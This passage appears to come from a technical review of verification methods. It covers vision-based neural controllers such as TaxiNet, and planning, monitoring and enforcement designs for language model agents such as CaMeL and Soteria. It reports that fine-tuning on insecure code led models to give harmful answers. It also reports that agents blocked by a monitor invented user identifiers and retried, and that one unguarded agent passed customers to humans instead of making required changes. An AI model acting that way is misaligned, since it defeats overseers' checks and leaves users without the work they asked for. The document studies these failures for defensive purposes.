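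A successful robustness proof covers only images close to the chosen ones. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correct outputs, since a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust. Small independent changes to pixels poorly represent dusk or a wet road, which change the whole picture at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that nobody knows how to turn these partial guarantees into a strong guarantee about the whole agent.

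Training for robustness can still be worthwhile. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied networks that steer centimetre-scale drones, modelled on winged seeds, along a target path. The training methods they tried improved both performance and robustness, but the researchers judged these methods "limited in scope and usefulness".

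### Replacing the camera with a generator

Another approach also covers the aircraft's motion. It replaces the camera with a second network that generates a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading. Together, the generator and the controller form one network with only four inputs: the position, the heading and two numbers that vary the image's appearance. A verifier can then cover the full range of each input.

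*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) lists the simplifications behind an earlier proof of this kind. The researchers reduced the image resolution, which allowed a smaller controller, and replaced the image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. They also assumed that the controller ran once per second, so an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would travel 5 metres between decisions.

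The four-input network is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), where verifiers check that its output stays within a margin of a simpler linear model's output. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses learned models in place of the camera. In its version of the taxiing problem, the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 16 seconds, which is 320 decisions at one every 0.05 seconds.

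These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a runway with standing water, a proof about the joined network does not establish how the aircraft behaves on one.

### Perception contracts

An engineer can avoid modelling images altogether by asking how accurate perception has to be. Suppose a car must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre of its lane. Let x be its true offset and x̂ the network's estimate. In each cycle, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, and wind can push the car by up to 0.2 metres:

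x′ = x − 0.5x̂ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

If the estimate is never wrong by more than δ, then

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5δ + 0.2.

A car that starts a cycle within 0.8 metres of the centre also ends it within 0.8 metres if 0.4 + 0.5δ + 0.2 ≤ 0.8, so the estimate's error δ can be at most 0.4 metres. The network's estimate must therefore be within 0.4 metres of the truth whenever the car is within 0.8 metres of the centre. This requirement is a perception contract, and it serves as the assumption in an assume-guarantee proof.

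*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that earlier researchers built contracts for perception software from data, for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove safety for the whole system. These proofs are rigorous, but their main assumption is that the perception software meets its contract. Engineers test that assumption on recorded inputs and outputs because the software and its surroundings are so complex.

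A contract can also be too strict for the network an engineer has. If one estimate in a thousand is off by more than 0.4 metres, the proof no longer applies. As Watson and colleagues point out, the contract then cannot be used to determine how likely an accident is.

### TaxiNet: checking the loop with measured errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates that likelihood for TaxiNet. The 24-layer network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. A controller uses the two estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The industrial partner supplied the safety properties, which require that the aircraft never gets more than 8 metres from the centreline and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

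The researchers divide the distance into five bands of 3.2 metres and the heading into left, straight and right. They then replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, which they obtain by running TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counting its outputs for each true position and heading. The table gives the results for the heading.

| True heading | Images | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
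|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, these probabilities form a Markov chain, which PRISM can analyse. The size of the chain depends on the number of bands, not the number of weights. PRISM analysed one of the properties over a horizon of 30 in less than 0.1 seconds.

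Multiplying the published probabilities shows how perception errors turn into unsafe motion. An aircraft that is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead should go straight, but it has a 27 per cent chance of turning right and a 12 per cent chance of turning left, which leaves a 61 per cent chance of going straight. A mistaken right turn takes it into the next band, pointing right. There the controller has a 76 per cent chance of turning it back, a 20 per cent chance of going straight on, further from the centreline, and a 4 per cent chance of turning right again, which breaks the limit on heading. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of turning too far within two steps.

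Part of this risk arises because TaxiNet estimates the heading much better when the aircraft points left than when it points right, a difference that the average accuracy doesn't show. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the cause, and that developers could use such patterns to choose additional training images.

As the researchers state, the guarantee assumes that the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft operates and that those conditions do not change. The chain also draws a fresh error at every step, but a real network that receives almost the same picture twice will probably make the same mistake twice. Repeated mistakes in one direction are more dangerous than mistakes that cancel out.

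The probabilities are themselves estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final results, but could not do so beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours, even after leaving out outputs that never occurred in the data. Those outputs may still be possible. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the left in the 629 images in which it was far to the right, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5 per cent for this error.

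### Discarding doubtful images

The same study adds a guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The researchers collected examples of large errors and used decision trees to find patterns of neuron values that accompanied them. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

The guard accepted 82 per cent of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on those images rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62 to 66 per cent for distance. With the new probabilities, the chance of turning too far within two steps falls from about 1.0 to 0.4 per cent.

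The chance of aborting is very small in the model because it treats each new picture as an independent attempt. But if low sun causes one rejection, a picture taken a moment later will probably be rejected too. The real system may therefore abort much more often than the model predicts.

### Working out what perception has to deliver

In their other study, Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the network out of the analysis. They first check that the aircraft is safe if perception is perfect, which rules out faults in the controller. Then they allow the estimates to take any value and work backwards from the unsafe states, removing every estimate that would make an unsafe state unavoidable. This produces the weakest assumption, which permits exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

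The assumption is much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three distance bands, the model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes about 82 seconds.

The method also produces requirements for single images, and these show that some errors are harmless. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the requirement allows the network to report that the aircraft is to the right and pointing right, to the right and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right. The controller turns left in all three cases. A test that accepts only the correct position and heading would count two of these outputs as failures.

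Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. But the assumption specifies precisely what perception must do, so developers can use it as a test or a training target, or to monitor the estimates while the aircraft moves. The researchers combined a monitor with the measured error rates of two versions of the network. For both versions, the probability that perception would violate the assumption at some point approached 1 as the run grew longer.

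### When conditions leave the data

These figures all depend on which images were counted. Watson and colleagues divided TaxiNet's dataset into bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. The researchers built a separate Markov chain for each condition and analysed two-stage journeys, with 20 steps in each stage. The table gives the worst-case probability of leaving the safe limits when the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

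| First stage | Second stage | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed data | Mixed data | 30.7% |

The last row combines all the images, as the earlier study did. Its result is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the right figure for one that taxis only in the dark. An engineer could not detect either error from the combined calculation. Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their model is coarse, so the comparison between conditions is more informative than any single figure.

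They also give a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody knows in advance. Let φ be a condition on the aircraft's likely positions at the start of a stage. Suppose that for every type of stage, an aircraft that starts in φ has an error with probability at most ε, and is in φ again at the end if it has had no error. Then the probability of an error in k stages, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

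The bound for ten stages is just under 10 per cent with ε = 0.01, which they proved for bright stages alone. For any mixture of bright and dark stages they used ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 97 per cent, so the rule is sound but guarantees almost nothing with perception this poor.

Other work on TaxiNet looks for failures in particular conditions. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) searches for images that lead the simulated aircraft off the runway in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to the images and starts the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline. The aircraft was required to have a 90 per cent likelihood of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres, and it did not meet this requirement. The method used in *SAVER* needs only sample runs. Estimating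 a distribution to within 0.1 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.1²), or 381 runs, whatever the size of the network.

Dividing the data into bright and dark works only for conditions that someone has thought of. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead measure whether a model built in one environment still fits another. They give each probability in the model a range, wide enough to allow for the limited data, and calculate the worst case over all the ranges. The result is a statement such as "the agent is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β". They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true probabilities there lie inside the ranges.

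For example, tests in daylight might put the probability of estimating the heading correctly between 88 and 94 per cent. If tests at night suggest 54 per cent, γ is close to 1 and the daylight guarantee no longer applies, though the agent may still be safe at night. Peper and colleagues tried the method on a simulated vehicle that follows waypoints and on a standard test problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and it reliably detected changed conditions. The method needs data from runs in the new environment, so it cannot warn about weather in which nobody has run the agent.

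### Modular and end-to-end driving

TaxiNet outputs two numbers that a person can understand, distance and heading. An end-to-end policy would turn the picture directly into a steering command. Engineers could still analyse the closed loop by counting how often each command, rather than each estimate, occurs at each true position. They would need to know which facts about the surroundings matter, but would not need access to any intermediate result.

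Defined intermediate results also let developers test perception separately by comparing its output with the truth. Păsăreanu and colleagues found this way that TaxiNet performs poorly when the aircraft points right. Intermediate results also help investigators locate faults. If a modular car hits a pedestrian who is missing from its list of detected objects, the fault lies in perception or earlier. If she is on the list but her predicted path leads away from the road, the fault lies in prediction. With an end-to-end policy, investigators must infer the fault from the images and the steering command.

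The argument against modules is that the interfaces between them discard information. If the perception module reports a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, the planner cannot take her distraction into account, however good it is. Designers also choose in advance what the interface can represent, so an unusual object may fit none of their categories.

Errors can also accumulate from one module to the next. Sifakis gives the example of ten database queries, each with a 0.9 probability of success, which have only a 0.35 probability of all succeeding. By the same calculation, a car with five modules that are each right 98 per cent of the time has all five right 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities underestimates reliability when later modules tolerate errors. For example, when an aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right,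 TaxiNet estimates both its position and heading correctly only 34 per cent of the time, but the controller still turns it left 76 per cent of the time.

That tolerance is also an argument for end-to-end training. If developers train perception on its own, an error that doesn't affect driving counts as much as one of the same size that sends the car off the road. Training on the final driving result gives weight to the errors that affect driving. As a compromise for modular systems, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose training perception to meet only the requirements derived from the controller. They suggest that the extra freedom could produce a better network, but leave this for future work.

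Some designs combine both approaches by keeping intermediate outputs inside one jointly trained network. The developer minimises a sum such as

L = L_driving + a·L_detection + b·L_prediction,

where the terms measure errors in the final path, the detected objects and their predicted movements, and a and b set their relative importance. Detection then improves in ways that help driving, and engineers can still read the list of objects.

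If the planner also receives the network's internal values, the list of detected objects is weaker evidence of why the car acted than it would be in a modular system. The car might brake because of something in those values that isn't on the list, or ignore a pedestrian who is. Engineers can test for this by deleting the pedestrian from the list and checking whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the list did not determine the decision. Joint training also removes a benefit of fixed interfaces, because retraining the network to plan better paths can change how it detects objects.

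Sifakis attributes the industry's gradual move towards modular designs to the need to understand behaviour as a combination of functions such as perception and decision-making. This is a reason to expect modular cars to be easier to inspect, but it does not show which design has fewer accidents.

### What fine-tuning changes elsewhere

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a smaller set of examples, usually to change one behaviour. Because the weights are shared, it can change others. Let θ stand for the weights. After a small training step of size η on example x, the output for a different input z changes by approximately

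−η ∇f(z) · ∇L(x),

where ∇L(x) is the direction in which the weights most increase the error on x, and ∇f(z) the direction in which they most increase the output for z. The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

Retraining a model to correct its output for one input can also change its outputs for others, even in a model with only two weights. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. The input (1, 1) gives 1.5 but should give 1. One training step can correct this by lowering both weights by 0.25. The input (1, 0) was not in the training data, but its output changes from 1, which was correct, to 0.75. In a large network, nobody can work out by inspection which other outputs have changed.

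Retraining a language model can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds directly on their study, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

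In the control experiments, neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Further training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause it, and the way the examples presented the code made a difference. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training.

A developer who tested only such a model's coding ability would have found the insecure code but missed the wider change. The subject of the training data is therefore a poor guide to which behaviours need retesting. The result does not show that fine-tuning usually has such effects, since the harmless datasets did not produce them.

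### Replacing a network inside unchanged software

The local replacement theorem for modules depends on comparing the old module's guarantees with the new one's. A retrained network usually has no stated guarantees, and higher average accuracy is not an adequate substitute.

A hypothetical retraining of TaxiNet, starting from its published error rates, shows why. The retrained network correctly identifies a straight heading in 80 per cent of cases instead of 67.5, with fewer false reports of "left". But when the aircraft points right, it outputs "left" in 25 per cent of cases instead of 10.7, and the correct answer correspondingly less often. Its overall accuracy for heading on the same images rises from 70 to 75 per cent. With the controller unchanged, the chance of turning too far within two steps also rises, from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, because the network makes more of the errors that the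 controller cannot tolerate.

Software tuned to the old network can fail as well. One of the guard's rules for TaxiNet checks whether neuron 85 in one layer has a value of at most −0.998. After retraining, quite different images may meet that condition. The guard would still run without an error message, but it might reject good images and accept bad ones. Developers would have to derive its rules again, using labelled images.

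Dividing the system into components limits how much of the other work developers must repeat. The weakest assumption depends only on the controller, the aircraft and the safety properties, so it remains valid for any new network. Developers must rebuild the table of error probabilities by running the new network on the labelled images, but PRISM can then repeat the analysis quickly. If they change the controller instead, they can keep the table but must recalculate the assumption.

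Developers of a language model agent can also replace the model while keeping the scaffold the same, but the model can output almost any text, so they have no equivalent of TaxiNet's 15 combinations of distance and heading. A new version may pass all of the scaffold's format checks and still request different actions. Developers can rerun the agent's tasks with both versions and look for tasks that only the old one completed. If the old version completes 900 of 1,000 tasks and the new one completes 930, the overall score shows only an improvement of 30, but the new version may have failed 40 tasks that the old one completed and gained 70 others.

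## Language model agents that write a plan before they act

Developers who replace the model in a language model agent have to rerun the agent's tasks, because nothing in the usual design specifies in advance which actions the model will request. In some newer designs, the model writes a plan that ordinary software can check before the agent calls any tools.

### The tool-calling loop

In the usual design, the scaffold builds a single text from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model reads this text and produces either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the model answers or the agent reaches a step limit.

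Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The model might request the booking's details and then request the cancellation. The second request can depend on anything in the model's input, including the airline's policy, the customer's wording and the database record. Instructions, data and the model's earlier choices are all part of the same input text, so the scaffold cannot determine which of them led to the cancellation.

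This leaves a verifier little to check before the agent starts. The scaffold's code describes the loop but not the order of the tool calls. An agent with 15 tools can make about 577 billion (15¹⁰) different sequences of ten calls, not counting differences in their arguments. If a model checker allows any call at any step, it will find a sequence that breaks almost any rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that with ReAct and similar designs, a full check is possible only after the model has generated the whole sequence.

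A runtime monitor can still examine each call just before it happens. It can enforce a rule that the agent must check a booking before cancelling it, but not a rule that the agent must read back every file it writes, because the monitor has to allow the write before the read can happen.

The single channel also makes an agent harder to modify, because a developer who edits its tone changes the same text that determines its tool calls. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, proposes putting the agent's instructions and manner in one trust domain and its audited actions in another, with a controlled bridge between them. Developers could then edit the persona without revalidating the actions. The paper is a single-author design study based on a pilot system for financial institutions and a small replication with coding agents. Xi claims no formal guarantee, and the separation depends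 on the bridge being built correctly.

### Workflows fixed in advance

A developer can restore a checkable structure by writing the steps herself as a state machine, in which some states call a tool and others call the model. The model can write text within a step or choose between the available transitions, but it cannot add a step. Frameworks such as LangGraph support this design.

Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a verifier that extracts a graph from a workflow written in any of four frameworks and checks it against structural and temporal rules. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule about where a person must approve an action. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Eighteen workflows are weak evidence of how common such faults are, but the results show that a quick check can find them.

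The result covers the order of the steps, not what the model writes within them, and it depends on an accurate extraction. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) objects that LangGraph's state machines have no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what a workflow does when it runs. A fixed workflow also handles only the situations its developer anticipated, so an agent that receives varied requests needs a way to produce new plans.

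### Translating the task for a classical planner

A classical planner is a search program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It reads two files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file lists the possible actions, each with preconditions and effects. For example, a delivery robot can drive from A to B if it is at A and a corridor connects them, and afterwards it is at B. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

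A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A checker only has to simulate the actions' listed effects, which is much easier than finding the plan.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only as a translator. An expert writes the domain file once. The model writes the problem file from a worked example and an ordinary-language description of the new problem. A classical planner searches for a plan, which the model translates into ordinary language.

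They tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In a domain where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for 30 per cent of the tasks, and the combined system found one for 90 per cent. In another, where robots paint floor tiles, neither solved any. Without the worked example, the combined system solved no tasks in any domain.

One of GPT-4's files looked like correct PDDL, but it used a condition, "empty", that the domain file did not define, and it omitted the fact that one block was on the table. An undefined condition stops the planner, but a file that names the wrong block in the goal would lead it to produce a valid plan for the wrong task.

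*TESS* (2026) notes that classical planners also rely heavily on specifications written by experts, and that most methods that combine them with language models are still limited to small problems. *L3M+P* (2025) reduces the work of specification by keeping the current state in a knowledge base, so users don't have to describe it for every task.

LLM+P produces a fixed list of actions, which suits a robot that has the positions of all the blocks. The airline's agent has to look up the booking to find out whether a customer has already flown, so its plan needs branches, which a program can provide.

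### Keeping data out of the planning step

CaMeL is a design in which the plan is a Python program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it separates planning from data. A planning model sees only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to Julie, it might write:

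```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = data_model("Summarise this text", notes)
send_message("Julie", summary)
```

The planning model never receives the notes. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads them and returns the summary. An execution layer runs the program and records which earlier values each new value depends on. Before each tool call, it can check these records against a policy. For example, a policy might forbid emailing text derived from private data to anyone who lacks permission to read that data.

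Peters-Gill and colleagues call such a program a control-flow plan. Given the tools' results, the program determines which tools run and in what order. Data can select a branch in the program but cannot add a new one. A verifier therefore has to consider only the paths in the program, and the example has just one. The summary may still be wrong, because the plan does not constrain what the second model writes.

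The separation rules out some ordinary requests. If a user asks the agent to carry out whatever tasks a document lists, the planning model cannot write the steps, because it cannot read the list. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports "comparable task performance" overall, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest. They also tested an extended version for several cooperating agents, using five language models. The reduction tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. The tests used no data policies, so the measured reduction does not include tasks that a strict policy would block.

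CaMeL's programs are harder to analyse before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even a restricted subset of Python keeps features that hinder such analysis, such as variables whose types can change during a run and errors that can redirect the program. The paper proposes using a small language designed for security instead. Gat faced the same trade-off with the language for his sequencer.

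### How Soteria represents and checks a plan

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, uses a small planning language of this kind. It checks plans against two sorts of specification. A tool contract states what must be true of a tool's inputs and what will then be true of its output. A policy specification restricts the order and content of calls. For example, one of the airline's rules requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not flown before it cancels a booking:

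∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : not_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation c, there must be an earlier check c′ of the same booking that returned "true". The sign ≺ means "happened before".

The model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, which consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action and may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the agent to take it. Here is a simplified version of a faulty plan that He and colleagues use as an example, under a policy that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking:

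```
LOOKUP:     booking = get_booking(id), then go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:  hours = time_since(booking), then go to DECIDE
DECIDE:     if hours <= 24 go to CANCEL, otherwise to REFUSE
CANCEL:     cancel(id), then go to DONE
```

Soteria translates the plan and the specifications into logical statements, which the automatic program verifier Dafny tries to prove. For each state s, Soteria builds a formula Σ(s) describing everything known about the plan's variables at that point. A guard adds its condition to the formula, and a tool call adds what the contract guarantees about the output. For instance, Σ(CANCEL) includes hours ≤ 24. If several paths lead to the same state, Σ allows for any of them.

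Dafny then checks that each tool call meets its contract. If P is the tool's precondition and g the guard on the transition, this requires

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

It also checks that the plan cannot get stuck. Each state must be reachable, and at least one guard must be true whenever the agent gets there:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

If the guards at DECIDE were hours < 24 and hours > 24, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would fail this check.

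The verifier checks the policies by keeping an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, inputs and results. Every policy must hold for the log at every end state. The example fails because the path to DONE contains a cancellation but no check of whether the customer has flown. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and reports the violated rule to the model.

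The log also records which tool results each variable depends on, so Soteria can enforce a rule that the agent must derive a refund from the booking's details instead of making up an amount. A refund can follow this rule and still be wrong, since twice the fare is also derived from the booking's details.

The model has eight retries to repair a plan. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the one that passed the most checks. To keep plans short, the model can call ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan relies only on that sub-plan's contract, much as in assume-guarantee reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts to plan a conversation turn with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

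### Enforcement and recovery while the agent runs

A language model also carries out the plan, and may depart from it. Soteria gives this model a flowchart of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive. A monitor checks every proposed call and blocks any that would break a contract or policy. If the model tries to cancel too early, the monitor returns a message that the model must first check whether the customer has flown, and the flowchart shows how to continue. If a tool returns something that its contract rules out, Soteria stops the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

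Guidance after a block matters because a blocked model may not find a permitted route by itself. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by two open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, the agents often invented user identifiers and tried again. Nobody has replicated these figures.

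Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that the plan allows next and accepts only fully verified plans. This makes the agent more predictable but can block harmless actions. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup. In normal mode, the monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

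### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested the normal mode on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, in which the model that ran the agent also played the customer. They also tested it on 43 file and terminal tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. For two of the four models tested, the table compares Soteria with an agent that had the same tools and written policy but no enforcement. Soteria's agents broke no rules, so all their completed tasks count as free of violations.

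| Tasks and model | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
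| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so the absence of violations is less surprising than it looks. The result confirms that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the airline's policy. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so the formulas may suit these tasks better than they would suit new tasks.

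The rise in completed tasks is more informative. In the retail tasks, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It called the expected tool in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required a database change. With Soteria, the plan specified which change to make, and the agent always called the expected tool.

Structure reduced the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon, from 13 of 43 for the unguarded Opus agent to 8 for Soteria's. Soteria's agent leads only if tasks with rule violations are not counted, and then by 8 to 5. Many of the rules are good working habits, such as reading back a file after writing it, and breaking one does not necessarily cause harm. Whether Soteria is better here depends on how much the user cares about those rules.

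He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, because the agent could still ignore a verified plan. The number fell to zero only when they added the monitor.

The experiment did not test the monitor without a plan, so the benefit of planning over monitoring alone is uncertain. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, which checks single tool calls against rules. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries for planning, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0 per cent, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. AgentSpec's agents averaged 4.4 violations per run.

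### Which stages the research covers

Soteria combines a formal specification, a check before execution and enforcement during execution. Few of the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed combine all three. Their survey sorts the studies by stage and records when each method acts. Specification turns requirements into precise rules, verification determines whether a plan satisfies them, and enforcement intervenes when the plan violates them. The table counts the studies in each category.

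| Stage | Before execution | During execution | After execution | No fixed moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Verification | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

One study belongs to both the specification and enforcement stages, and six others belong to none of the stages because they are surveys or introduce basic agent designs. All nine methods that verify before execution use model checking, static analysis or theorem proving, and some verify ordinary programs instead of agents' plans. The six applied after execution are benchmarks or use a language model as the judge.

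A third dimension of the classification is the formal basis of each method. Temporal logic is the most common, with 13 studies. Only one study uses a probabilistic model, although language models are random to some degree. Dantas and colleagues compare seven verification and enforcement systems. Most address the order of actions and the use of tools, but none fully checks whether the credentials and identifiers an agent supplies are genuine. The agents that invented user identifiers failed on this point.

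These counts are approximate because one reviewer selected the studies, and a repeated search in September 2026 found ten earlier papers that the survey should have included. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "Very Low", usually because a claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof is reliable only if the specification is correct, and a language model may have written the specification too. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Its syntax was valid in 96.1 per cent of cases, but it described the intended problem in only 24.8 per cent. The best model trained specially for this task described the intended problem in 34.2 per cent.

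Newer models seem to do better. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), who work for a company that uses automated planning, tested six models on informal goals written by video game testers. They report significant progress, with occasional failures caused by ambiguous wording or by limits in what the domain file can express. The models had to write only the goal, which is easier than writing a whole problem file. Even a better model cannot resolve every ambiguity, because sometimes only the person who wrote the request knows what it means.

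The architecture affects how much damage a mistranslation can do. LLM+P translates every new problem, so each task brings a new chance of error, and nobody reviews the translated file. Soteria uses a model to draft the policies as formulas once for each domain, and a person then compares them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, for sets of 24 to 41 formulas, and the agent can reuse them for every task.

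But Soteria does not formalise the customer's request, so it can prove that a plan follows the airline's rules without showing that the plan cancels the booking the customer meant. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 12 per cent of the airline tasks while satisfying every specification.

### When the steps depend on what the agent finds

Until a coding agent has found the fault, it can't list the files it will edit. Dantas and colleagues consider this a basic limit of checking in advance, since static methods need a finite workflow and most deployed agents work out their steps as they go. They estimate that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

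Branches help when the developer or model can foresee the possible results. Otherwise, the agent can make a new plan after learning more. Soteria replans at every turn of a conversation, which is why it costs more than the unguarded agent on the airline and retail tasks. It costs less on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan. However, a proof about one plan applies only until the agent replaces that plan.

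Soteria also rejects plans that contain cycles. A plan can apply an action to every item in a list, but it can't repeat edits to the code until the tests pass. A developer could allow a fixed number of attempts instead, but this would make the plan longer. He and colleagues did not test Soteria on large programming tasks, so its results don't show how effective verified plans would be for them.

### Whether stronger models need the structure

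Liu and colleagues built LLM+P because language models in 2023 were bad at planning. That is no longer true of the strongest ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models and classical planners on 360 new tasks in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

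*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even larger gap on problems chosen to be hard for classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while two classical planners, limited to 300 seconds per problem, solved between 15 and 65 per cent.

These results weaken the case for having a classical planner do the search, but not the case for using a formal plan. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate validator and discarded those that failed. The models were not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, and even the best left 115 tasks unsolved. The validator could check their plans only because the tasks came with a formal description of the actions and the goal. With that description, developers can switch to a stronger model and still rely on the same check. Classical planners also still need far less computation, often solving a task in seconds on one processor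 core.

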